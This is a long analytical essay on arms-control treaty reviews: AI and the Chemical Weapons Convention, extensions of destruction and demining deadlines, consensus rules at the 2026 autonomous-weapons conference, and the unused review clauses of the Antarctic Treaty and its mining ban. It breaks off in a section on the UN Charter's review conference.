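In January 2025 a temporary working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board began a year-long study of AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that AI was already changing chemistry in ways that matter for the treaty. Software can plan a synthesis by working backwards from a desired molecule to available ingredients, and other tools can predict how toxic a new molecule will be. These tools could help the OPCW anticipate new threats, but they could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design a poison. Automated laboratories that people can operate remotely might also remove some of the usual signs of a weapons programme, such as a concentration of specialists.

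The working group also suggested ways to use AI in inspections. Software could extract data from decades of declarations and flag inconsistencies for human experts to check, and satellite images could help teams prepare for visits.

The group concluded that AI is currently advancing too quickly for any single, time-limited study to remain sufficient, and it recommended continued monitoring through regular staff assessments and expert meetings. The same reasoning applies to a review held every five years. The OPCW has already moved part of this work to a shorter cycle by making emerging technologies a standing item at the regular sessions of both the Council and the annual conference. In this respect it is ahead of the BWC, whose parties are still negotiating a standing body to review science.

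The sixth review is due in 2028. If the Council follows the timetable it used last time, it will set up a preparatory group in the spring of 2027. The Council's agenda for July 2025 included an item called "Follow-up to the Review Conferences" (OPCW, 2025), although the last two reviews had produced no agreed report.

The parties should find it easier to agree on Syria in 2028, since its new government cooperates with the investigators and accepts that it inherited undeclared weapons. But Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using toxic chemicals in their war, and a draft that discusses those accusations could fail as the last two did. The parties could then vote on the draft, as Article VIII allows, or leave the substance to the next annual conference.

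## Missed deadlines and extension requests in disarmament treaties

A duty to destroy weapons or clear mines continues after its deadline, unlike New START's limits, so the other parties must decide what to do when a state is late. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed only one extension, and the two states with the largest stockpiles missed the extended deadline by years. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions let states request more time repeatedly.

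### The chemical weapons deadline

The CWC gave governments until 29 April 2007, ten years after it entered into force, to destroy their most dangerous chemical weapons, such as those filled with sarin, VX or mustard agent. A government that expected to be late could ask for an extension, but it had to apply at least a year before the deadline. The request had to state the length of the extension, the reasons for it and a detailed plan for destroying the weapons. The annual conference decided on the request after the Executive Council made a recommendation. Any extension had to be the "minimum necessary" and could not go past 29 April 2012.

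Most possessor states needed extra time. The table's figures come from Asada (2014), *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and its last two completion dates come from OPCW (2017) and OPCW (2023).

| State | Declared stock | Final deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 tons | April 2007 (no extension) | July 2007 |
| South Korea | About 2,000 tons | December 2008 | July 2008 |
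| India | About 2,000 tons | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Russia | About 40,000 tons | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | About 28,000 tons | April 2012 | July 2023 |

Albania told the Council two days before its deadline that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It never applied for an extension, so it was technically in breach for about two months. South Korea and India finished within their extensions, but each had only about a twentieth as much to destroy as Russia.

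The conference gave Russia and the United States the longest extension the treaty allowed. The OPCW's *Request by the United States of America* (2006) attached conditions, including a progress report every 90 days and a detailed plan each year. By the end of 2011, Russia had destroyed 60 per cent of its stock and the United States 90 per cent, according to the OPCW's report for that year. Russia had about 16,000 tons left and was destroying roughly 4,000 a year. The remaining American weapons were in Colorado and Kentucky. The destruction plants there were not ready, partly because local opposition to incineration had led Congress to require a search for other methods.

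### The decision to let destruction continue

The Executive Council was discussing the likely overrun a year before the deadline. Under Article XII, the conference can suspend a member's rights, as it later did with Syria. Asada reports that the Council did not consider suspension viable. The conference had also warned in 2010 against any action that would rewrite the treaty's provisions, which made moving the deadline awkward.

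Members instead adopted OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), which covered Russia, the United States and Libya. Libya's destruction work had stopped when equipment failed in February 2011, and a UN embargo then held up the spare part. The decision confirmed that no further extension was possible but did not say that a state would violate the treaty by missing the date. If the three governments were late, they had to finish "in the shortest time possible" and follow a new set of procedures:

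- Each government would submit a plan with its own completion date and the quantities it expected to destroy each year.
- Each would report to every regular session of the Council and to the annual conference, and the director-general would report separately, using information from inspectors.
- The conference would examine progress every year, and the review conference would carry out a fuller assessment.
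- Council delegations would visit the destruction sites and, if possible, meet members of parliament as well as officials.

Some of this reporting already existed under the 2006 extension. The visits and the separate annual examination gave other governments more chances to ask about delays, although the three states held their briefings in closed meetings. The decision set no penalty for missing the new completion dates.

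The conference approved the decision by 101 votes to one, with Iran opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. The Iranian ambassador called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" but did not mention Russia, which had about five times as much left to destroy. Iran wanted the conference to recognise the breach, report it to the UN, set a short time limit and hold a special conference to review the decision. Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme than with chemical weapons.

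Iran was right about the obligation, whatever its motives. Under the 2006 extension, the United States "must destroy" the weapons by April 2012, and the 2011 decision did not change that duty. The decision also let the states that were already late set their own completion dates. Asada describes the arrangement as an informal non-compliance procedure, a way to help a state return to its obligations without accusing it of wrongdoing.

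Other members kept up milder pressure. Non-aligned members and China expressed "serious concern" about the missed deadline while noting that work was continuing (NAM CWC States Parties and China, 2013). Iran (2021) was still protesting about the American delay nine years after the deadline. Russia finished about five and a half years late, and the United States more than eleven years late. The American government had, however, promised to finish by 30 September 2023 (US Department of Defense, 2023), and it did so in July.

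### Ten years to clear mined land

The Mine Ban Convention, a 1997 treaty prohibiting anti-personnel mines, depends much more heavily on extensions. Article 5 requires each member to clear all mined land under its control within ten years of the treaty taking effect for that member. A member that can't do so may ask the other parties for up to ten more years, and may apply again when that period ends. The parties decide each request by a majority of those present and voting.

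Under Article 5, a request must give:

- the length of the proposed extension
- the reasons for it, including the work done so far, the money and equipment available, and the obstacles to clearance
- the humanitarian, social, economic and environmental effects of the delay

A state that requests another extension must also explain what it did during the previous one. A small committee of member states examines each request and prepares an analysis before the annual meeting. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records that the parties agreed at their 2024 review conference to keep meeting every year until the next review conference.

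The first mine-clearance deadlines fell in 2009. More than a dozen states cleared their land within ten years, but 15 applied for more time in 2008 and all of them received it. *Clear mines*, from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, calls the number of extensions "alarmingly large", since they were supposed to be for exceptional cases. According to the paper, several states could have avoided applying if they had started earlier or worked more efficiently. Britain, for example, had not begun clearing the Falkland Islands when it requested ten more years in 2008, and it finished in 2020.

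By late 2025, 32 members still had clearance deadlines and only five had finished clearance since 2014, according to *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) by the mine-clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG). Because the first term is ten years, most of the 32 had received at least one extension. The others were mainly recent members, such as Sri Lanka, or countries with newly laid mines. In December 2025 the parties approved Cambodia's third extension, to the end of 2030, according to AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025).

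#### The requests of 2025

The committee's report (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025) lists 14 states that had to apply for extensions by 31 March 2025. The committee sent them reminders in January. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) shows that 12 had applied by October. Senegal applied on 3 November, seven months late and four weeks before the meeting that would consider its request, and Mali had still not applied. Ecuador, which was not on the list, had told the committee in June that it would miss its December deadline.

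Of the 13 requests received by October, only Argentina's lacked a work plan covering several years. Argentina has a deadline because it claims the Falkland Islands, but it cannot send deminers to territory that Britain governs and says it has cleared. An extension preserves Argentina's legal position without advancing clearance.

Some states also fall behind between requests. Six owed the committee updated work plans in 2025 as a condition of earlier extensions. They included Chad and Guinea-Bissau, which were also among nine states that released no land in 2024 or did not report whether they had. The updates can help the committee notice a problem years before the next deadline, but only if governments send them and other members respond.

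### Shorter extensions for cluster munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its members have ten years to clear contaminated land. They can request extensions of up to five years each, but no longer than strictly necessary. The parties can grant less time than a state requests and can propose benchmarks for its progress.

| | Chemical weapons | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
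|---|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Longest extension | To 15 years in total | 10 years | 5 years |
| Further extensions | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who examines requests | Executive Council | Committee of member states | Group of states and outside experts |

Extension requests under the Convention on Cluster Munitions must include more measurements than the landmine treaty specifies. A government has to report the total contaminated area, how much it has cleared and how much remains. The convention's *Extension requests to be considered at the 13th Meeting of States Parties* shows that Afghanistan submitted its request in December 2024, nine months before the meeting, with annexes on clearance methods and quality checks. The secretariat publishes these documents online.

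Outsiders also take part in the formal analysis. Mine Action Review, a research project that assesses clearance programmes, sits on the analysis group with governments including the Netherlands and Switzerland, according to its *Statement on Agenda item 9* (2025). Its annual monitoring also assesses whether states submit their requests on time, as shown in its *2026 results of LAP monitoring* (2026).

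Shorter extensions have not stopped clearance from running late. According to MAG (2026), Mine Action Review judged that no member would finish by the treaty's review conference in September 2026, although nine could finish by 2031 with enough money.

### Did leniency work?

The case for leniency is that it kept states inside the treaties, working and reporting. Russia and the United States accepted inspections until they had destroyed their last declared chemical weapons. Batsanov called the 2011 decision a good solution "under the circumstances", because it put the delay on record while allowing the two countries to finish destroying their weapons. Suspending their rights would not have sped up the construction of destruction plants, and it could have made their legislatures less willing to cooperate.

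But it is hard to show that either country would have stopped work without the decision. In 1985, before the CWC existed, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. Russia had received foreign help, and in 2002 the G8 countries had promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a programme that included chemical weapons destruction. Both governments wanted to get rid of weapons that were dangerous to store, so their eventual success is weak evidence for how a treaty should treat a government that wants to keep its weapons.

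Critics of leniency argue that governments learn to ignore a deadline if they expect other parties to approve more time. The landmine record gives this argument some support. In 2014 the parties set a goal of completing clearance by 2025, but a Landmine Monitor researcher told UN News (2025) that "2030 seems to be the new 2025". In 2025 Oman became the first member in five years to complete clearance.

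The number of extensions a country has had is a poor guide to its effort. Cambodia, on its third extension, was among the three countries that accounted for 81 per cent of the mined land cleared worldwide in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Croatia, another of the three, has cleared all its known mines after two extensions. A heavily mined country may work hard for 25 years and still miss a deadline that a country with little contamination could meet easily.

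Clearance also depends on donors, who have no deadline of their own. The United States froze funding across the sector in 2025, which left programmes that relied on it short of money. Refusing extensions that year would have put affected countries in breach without supplying the missing funds.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Convention because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian attack. None of them had a clearance deadline to avoid, so their withdrawals are weak evidence for either side.

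A better test would compare how much land each country cleared before and after an extension, allowing for changes in funding and fighting. If clearance slowed once a government had more time, the critics would have a strong case. If it met the yearly targets in the request, the extension would have served as a working plan.

### What makes an extension useful

A hypothetical request shows why the plan needs costs and yearly targets. Suppose a country has 100 square kilometres left to clear, clears 8 a year at $1 million per square kilometre, and requests five more years. To finish on time, it would have to clear 20 a year and raise its annual budget from $8 million to $20 million. Unless it can name the source of the extra $12 million a year, the other parties should expect it to return in five years with 60 square kilometres still to clear.

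A ten-year request would be more realistic because it would need only $10 million a year. But if the budget stayed at $8 million, the country would finish the decade with 20 square kilometres uncleared, and nobody would have had to reconsider the plan. A five-year limit reveals the problem sooner but risks encouraging governments to promise a pace they cannot reach. Governments must also apply more often, and MAG (2025) notes that preparing a request takes significant technical effort. A ten-year extension with a compulsory update halfway might get most of the benefit with less paperwork.

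Outside analysis helps because the governments that vote on an extension request may need the same favour later and have little reason to embarrass a fellow member. Outside groups have interests too, and a charity may hesitate to criticise the government of a country where it works. MAG congratulated several of its own partner countries on their 2025 requests. Outside analysis is most convincing when the figures are public and other experts can check them against the state's yearly reports.

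A limit on the total delay is harder to design. The CWC's 15-year limit prevented Russia and the United States, the two largest possessors, from legally obtaining more time, but the other members had no agreed procedure for what came next. They had to create one months before the deadline, when both countries already knew they would miss it. The landmine treaty avoids this problem by allowing any number of extensions, so a government that keeps applying may never be in breach. Drafters could combine the two approaches by allowing a fixed number of extensions and deciding in advance what reporting, inspections or loss of rights would follow if a state still had not finished.

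## Consensus rules and the 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

The Mine Ban Convention's members can settle a disputed extension request by majority vote, but review conferences almost never vote on matters of substance, even where their rules allow it. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, cannot vote on such matters at all. The treaty's five protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

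### What the rules of procedure allow

| Review conference | If consensus on substance fails | Votes on substance at a review |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (NPT) | Two-thirds vote after 48 hours | None |
| Biological (BWC) | Two-thirds vote after 48 hours | None |
| Chemical (CWC) | Two-thirds vote after 24 hours | None, though other sessions have voted |
| Conventional weapons (CCW) | No vote | None |

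The president of an NPT review must exhaust all efforts at consensus before holding a vote. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) note in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that the rules do not define what this requires, which gives the president wide discretion. To pass, a text needs two thirds of the votes cast and the support of a majority of the states taking part in the conference. If 150 states attended and only 90 voted, 60 votes would meet the two-thirds requirement, but the text would still need 76.

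Procedural disputes are easier to settle. An NPT conference can vote on them immediately, and the OPCW's rules require only a simple majority of the members present and voting. If OPCW members disagree about whether a question is procedural, they treat it as substantive unless two thirds decide otherwise, so a narrow majority cannot win a dispute about substance by calling it procedural.

The CCW's rules provide for neither kind of vote. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only requires the conference to take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the convention, and does not mention consensus. The single-state veto comes largely from practice, but a majority would struggle to remove it because Rule 51 requires a conference decision to amend the rules, and any state can block that decision too.

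### Why conferences avoid voting

Most governments think an NPT document adopted by vote would be politically weak, according to Ebo and Prizeman, who both work for the UN's disarmament office. Two thirds of the parties could call for deeper cuts in nuclear arsenals, but only the nuclear powers could make them. The OPCW's members had more reason to vote on Syria because their own secretariat could carry out the decision.

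States also use consensus out of habit. The committee that prepared the BWC's 2022 review chose to make its own decisions by consensus, according to the Indian defence institute IDSA (2022). Parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons can decide by a two-thirds vote without any waiting period, yet they adopted every decision at their first three meetings by consensus. Governments may also hesitate to outvote another state because they could be in the minority next time.

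Holding one vote need not end the practice of deciding by consensus. At a 2018 review of the UN's programme against illicit small arms, two states objected to references to ammunition. Delegates voted on the disputed paragraphs, adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none, and returned to consensus at later meetings.

### The talks before the conference

CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus in September 2026. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires human control and judgement to ensure compliance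 with the law, and lists measures to reduce risk.

States weakened the text to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethics, or whether a system is predictable and explainable. Even so, 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, by then favoured negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

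Governments came to the November conference with different plans:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Peru also favoured a two-year process leading to a binding protocol.
- Britain, France and Germany supported talks that left the legal form open.
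- The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding text.
- Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### The dispute over observers

Russia had objected to observers at CCW meetings for years. On the last day of its May 2023 session, the expert group excluded observer states, international organisations and civil society at Russia's insistence (Moyes, 2023, *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*). In 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, so delegates had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's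 Objections to Civil Society*). By late 2025 the parties seemed to be struggling to find anyone willing to preside over the 2026 review conference, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025). Julien Thöni of Switzerland eventually took the post.

In 2026 Russia's main target was the European Union, an observer that often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia demanded that observers speak only in a single slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that a speaker had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. Ireland, which held the EU's rotating presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected. In the week before the review, two meetings on the CCW's protocols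 on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas.

Russia blocked the review conference's agenda at the opening session on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute also prevented agreement on the rules of procedure and led to some formal meetings being cancelled. Delegates negotiated over autonomous weapons behind closed doors but did not carry out the full review of the convention, which should have examined how its existing rules were working. At the OPCW, a simple majority could have settled such a procedural dispute on the first day.

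Russia let the talks on autonomous weapons go ahead. This fits its position in September that the CCW was the best place to discuss them and that moving the discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A clear majority of the parties supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

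| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one without that presumption |
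| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The parties agreed to spend two years elaborating an instrument by consensus and left its legal status undecided.

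Thöni called the result a significant achievement (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). He told AFP that the next stage should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

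The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, under which experts had to produce only the elements of an instrument. Delegates now have to draft the instrument itself, and they have a target date. But around 100 countries had supported binding rules, and the conference does not require any government to change anything about its weapons. Russia, the United States or any other party can still block the text, its legal form or its adoption in 2028.

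### The argument over consensus

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the negotiations. The General Assembly decides by majority, and Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* suggests that this helps explain why governments took the subject to the CCW instead. A rule on autonomous weapons will have little effect on the battlefield if the armies that use them reject it. Consensus also lets the majority later cite what other states accepted. In September, Russia and the United States accepted a text that requires human control, and they would find it awkward to deny that now. Their acceptance has limits, however, because Russia also maintains that each state should decide what form the control takes.

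Critics reply that consensus lets the most reluctant government decide how ambitious a text can be. The majority gave up a protocol, then the presumption of a protocol, and then the word "negotiate", and still got no promise that Russia would accept binding rules. A broader text with fewer supporters might have changed behaviour more, at least among the states that accepted it.

Consensus also lets a state use one subject to gain leverage over another. Russia could hold up the whole conference over whether the European Union may criticise the war in Ukraine, which is unrelated to autonomous weapons. The same rule has helped keep the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, from conducting substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into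 a requirement "without which action is impossible".

Consensus rules can also obscure how many governments oppose a text. Ebo and Prizeman observe that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus. The United States had also opposed a mandate for binding rules, but because Russia resisted the 2 a.m. wording, Washington did not have to accept or reject it in public.

Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states consider requiring consensus only for decisions of substance. Under such a rule, the CCW's parties could probably have adopted their agenda in November, though Russia might have argued that the right to address the conference was a matter of substance. Russia could still have vetoed a mandate to negotiate. A government can also let a text pass and declare that it does not consider itself bound, as Russia and Belarus did with a UN framework on managing ammunition. This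 preserves the agreement for everyone else but lets states choose which parts they follow.

### Routes around a blocked conference

Supporters of a treaty can start negotiations under the CCW without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Article 8 lets any party propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough if they all supported this route too. But the conference would still need a rule for adopting its text, and states that oppose a treaty could attend and insist on consensus.

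Governments have also left forums where negotiations were blocked. They can take a finished text to the UN General Assembly for a vote, ask the Assembly to set up a negotiation, or write a treaty among willing states.

| Treaty | How states got around the obstacle | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | The General Assembly adopted it by vote after the Conference on Disarmament could not | The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 |
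| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Willing states negotiated it, with a two-thirds vote available | The United States, Russia and China |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Willing states negotiated it in a process launched by Norway | The United States, Russia and China |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | The General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus | The United States and Russia |
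| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | A conference set up by the General Assembly adopted it by 122 votes to 1 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

A General Assembly vote can overcome an objection to a text, but it cannot make the objector ratify the treaty. The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by particular states, several of which have not ratified it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid that problem by taking effect once a modest number of states had joined. Support in the Assembly appears strong. In 2025 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the Buddhist organisation SGI (2025).

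The landmine treaty is the usual model for a negotiation among willing states. The CCW's first review conference, which opened in 1995, failed to agree on comprehensive measures against anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited interested governments to a separate conference, and by September 1997 delegates were negotiating a complete ban in Oslo. Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also move their negotiations outside the CCW.

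The treaty would bind only its members, and countries that expect to face Russian autonomous weapons might come to see membership as a military disadvantage, as the five states that left the Mine Ban Convention did. The absence of the major powers may also matter more than it did for mines. Many armies already owned mines and could give them up, whereas the United States and Russia are among the main developers of autonomous weapons.

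Stop Killer Robots argues that willing states should go ahead with a treaty anyway, to protect existing legal principles and civilians in current wars. The treaty could at least settle what its members may build, buy and use, and would give them a common standard for judging others. It would be most useful if it included countries that manufacture components or host foreign forces, since their obligations could affect governments outside the treaty.

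Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged governments to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW. The threat of one might make Russia and the United States more flexible, since neither would have a veto over its text. But the two-year mandate could delay such a process, because governments that support a treaty and don't want to break with the major powers can now argue for waiting until 2028.

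## The Antarctic review clauses that nobody has used

Since June 1991, any of 29 governments has been able to force a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty, but none has done so. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, by contrast, any party can stop a conference from acting. A related agreement that bans mining in Antarctica gives the same 29 governments a similar right to call a conference from 2048. The UN Charter has also contained a review clause since 1945, and its members have never held the conference it describes.

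### A security treaty for a continent

Twelve countries signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) in Washington after their scientists had worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. The treaty entered into force on 23 June 1961 and covers everything south of 60° South. Article I is a disarmament measure, although the treaty is now best known for protecting research. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Armed forces may go there only to support science or other peaceful work. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

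The right of inspection is broader than anything in the NPT or the BWC. Under Article VII, observers may enter any station at any time and fly over any area, and governments must announce their expeditions and any military personnel in advance. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Antarctic Treaty* (2013) counts more than 40 inspections between 1961 and 2009. The United States and Russia later carried out joint inspections.

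The treaty also set aside a territorial dispute. Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway had claimed parts of Antarctica, and several of the claims overlapped. Article IV does not require any country to give up its claim or recognise another's. It bars new or larger claims while the treaty is in force, and nothing a country does in that time can strengthen or weaken its case. The United States and Russia have made no claims but say they have the right to make them.

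The consultative parties make the decisions. They are the 12 original signatories and the later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* counts 29 of them among the treaty's 57 parties.

### Article XII and the way out

The Antarctic Treaty has no end date. Article XII covers amendment and review, and the consultative parties can amend the treaty at any time if all of them agree and ratify the change. Readers have sometimes mistaken the review date for an end date. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, for example, summarised the article as keeping the treaty in force for at least 30 years.

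Article XII(2) provides a second procedure, which became available 30 years after the treaty entered into force. Any consultative party can request a review by writing to the US government, which holds the treaty's official documents. A conference of all the parties must then meet as soon as practicable. It can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, including a majority of the consultative parties. But the amendment takes effect only when every consultative party has ratified it, so a consultative party that loses the vote can still block the change.

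The Antarctic Treaty has no ordinary withdrawal clause like the NPT's. A government that wanted to leave on its own would need a review conference to approve an amendment that then failed to take effect within two years. Any party could then give notice and leave two years later, so withdrawal would take at least four years from the end of the conference. Because a review conference can open the way to withdrawal, other governments might reasonably suspect that a country requesting one was preparing to leave.

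### Why no government has asked

Before 1991, some American analysts warned that the treaty could face major revision that year, or even end. The date passed without a request for a review. Governments have rarely explained why, and their Antarctic meetings are unusually closed. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that the parties published the minutes of their 2026 meeting in Hiroshima in record time, but only after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pushed for more openness. Any explanation must therefore rest mainly on the treaty's rules and on what governments have done.

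The territorial claims are probably the strongest reason nobody has used the review clauses. Article IV protects countries on both sides of the dispute, but only while the treaty lasts. Claimants keep their legal positions without having to defend them, and other countries can work anywhere on the continent without accepting those claims. If a failed review led important members to leave, both groups could lose this protection, so a government seeking a small improvement would risk the most valuable part of the treaty.

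A review would also give a reformer little extra power, since any amendment would still need every consultative party's ratification. The same governments can already adopt new measures by unanimous approval at their regular meetings, now held every year. They also negotiated separate agreements on seals in 1972 and marine life in 1980. In October 1991, less than four months after the right to a review began, they made one of their largest additions by signing the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), which supplements the treaty without amending it (Article 4).

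Regular meetings do not guarantee agreement. The parties took 40 years to decide on a permanent secretariat and almost 13 to agree on liability for environmental emergencies. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that the commission set up under the 1980 marine life agreement has failed for ten years in a row to create a new marine protected area. The latest failure concerned the western Antarctic Peninsula. A review conference would not have solved the problem, because amendments to the treaty also require unanimity.

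### The mining ban after 2048

The consultative parties first planned to regulate mining. In 1988, after six years of talks, they finished a convention that would have permitted it under strict controls. The convention could not take effect unless every country with a territorial claim joined, and Australia and France refused. Australia pushed for a comprehensive environmental agreement instead (Australian Antarctic Program, *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*). The resulting Protocol took effect on 14 January 1998, after all 26 countries that had consultative status in 1991 had ratified it (Dodds 2021, *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty 30th anniversary*).

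Article 7 of the Protocol prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". Many people believe that this ban expires in 2048. In fact it has no end date, and the Protocol does not schedule an automatic review for that year either. Under Article 25, any consultative party may request a review conference once the Protocol has been in force for 50 years. The rules for changing the mining ban will then be different:

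| | Until January 2048 | From January 2048, at a review conference |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a change | All consultative parties | A majority of all the parties, including 20 of the 26 consultative parties of 1991 |
| Bringing it into force | Ratification by all consultative parties | Ratification by three quarters of the consultative parties, including all 26 from 1991 |
| A binding mining regime | Required | Required |
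| Right to leave if the change stalls | None | After three years, on two years' notice |

Despite the new majorities, any of the 26 countries from the 1991 group could still block the change, because all of them would have to ratify it. Only Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine, which gained consultative status later, would lose their veto. With 29 consultative parties, the three-quarters rule would require only 22 ratifications. It would become an extra obstacle only if there were at least 35 consultative parties, when it would require 27.

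Under Article 25(5), governments also cannot remove the mining ban unless a binding legal regime is in force to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. That regime must fully protect the positions on territory that Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* preserves. The 1988 convention was an attempt at such a regime, but two claimants were enough to stop it. *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, published by the American think tank CSIS, lists the requirement for a binding regime among the main obstacles to commercial mining.

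The right to leave is the larger change. If a review conference in January 2049 adopted an amendment lifting the ban, and the amendment had not taken effect by January 2052, any party could then give notice and leave the Protocol in January 2054. An April 1991 draft had required all the consultative parties to agree to any change, even after 50 years, but the United States insisted on weakening that requirement. A country that left the Protocol would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty, so it could not claim the land it mined, and other governments could inspect the site.

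#### How secure is the ban?

Governments and environmental groups have tried to correct the mistaken belief in a 2048 expiry date. *The Antarctic Treaty*, by the conservation coalition ASOC, stresses that neither agreement has a termination date. The consultative parties reaffirmed the ban in 2016, which the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* presents as part of their regular practice. Their 2023 Helsinki declaration warned against the myth of an expiry date, according to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*.

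Daily Maverick (2024) also argues that these reassurances omit that the ban can still be lifted after 2048 and that a single country can call for a review. This is correct, but a country acting alone could not get much further. If it belonged to the 1991 group, it would need 19 others from that group to adopt a change, and no country gains the right to withdraw unless a change is adopted. The ban looks safe against one determined government but less so against a large coalition that wants to mine.

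The exception for scientific research may cause trouble sooner, because a government can test it without requesting a review. After reports about Russian surveys, Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, promised in May 2024 to oppose any mining or drilling. Rosgeo, the Russian state exploration company, replied that the surveys were lawful science, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024). A survey for oil can use much the same methods as geological research, so other governments have to judge the operator's intent, as they do with a laboratory under the BWC.

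### The conference promised in the UN Charter

Article 109 of the UN Charter provides for a conference of all members to review the Charter. At the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, smaller countries objected to giving the Security Council's five permanent members a veto, and the review clause helped persuade them to sign. The American delegate John Foster Dulles acknowledged that acceptance had depended on "an opportunity to review it in the light of experience", as the political scientist Justin Haner recalls in *Momentum finally to change the UN Charter* (Foreign Policy In Focus).

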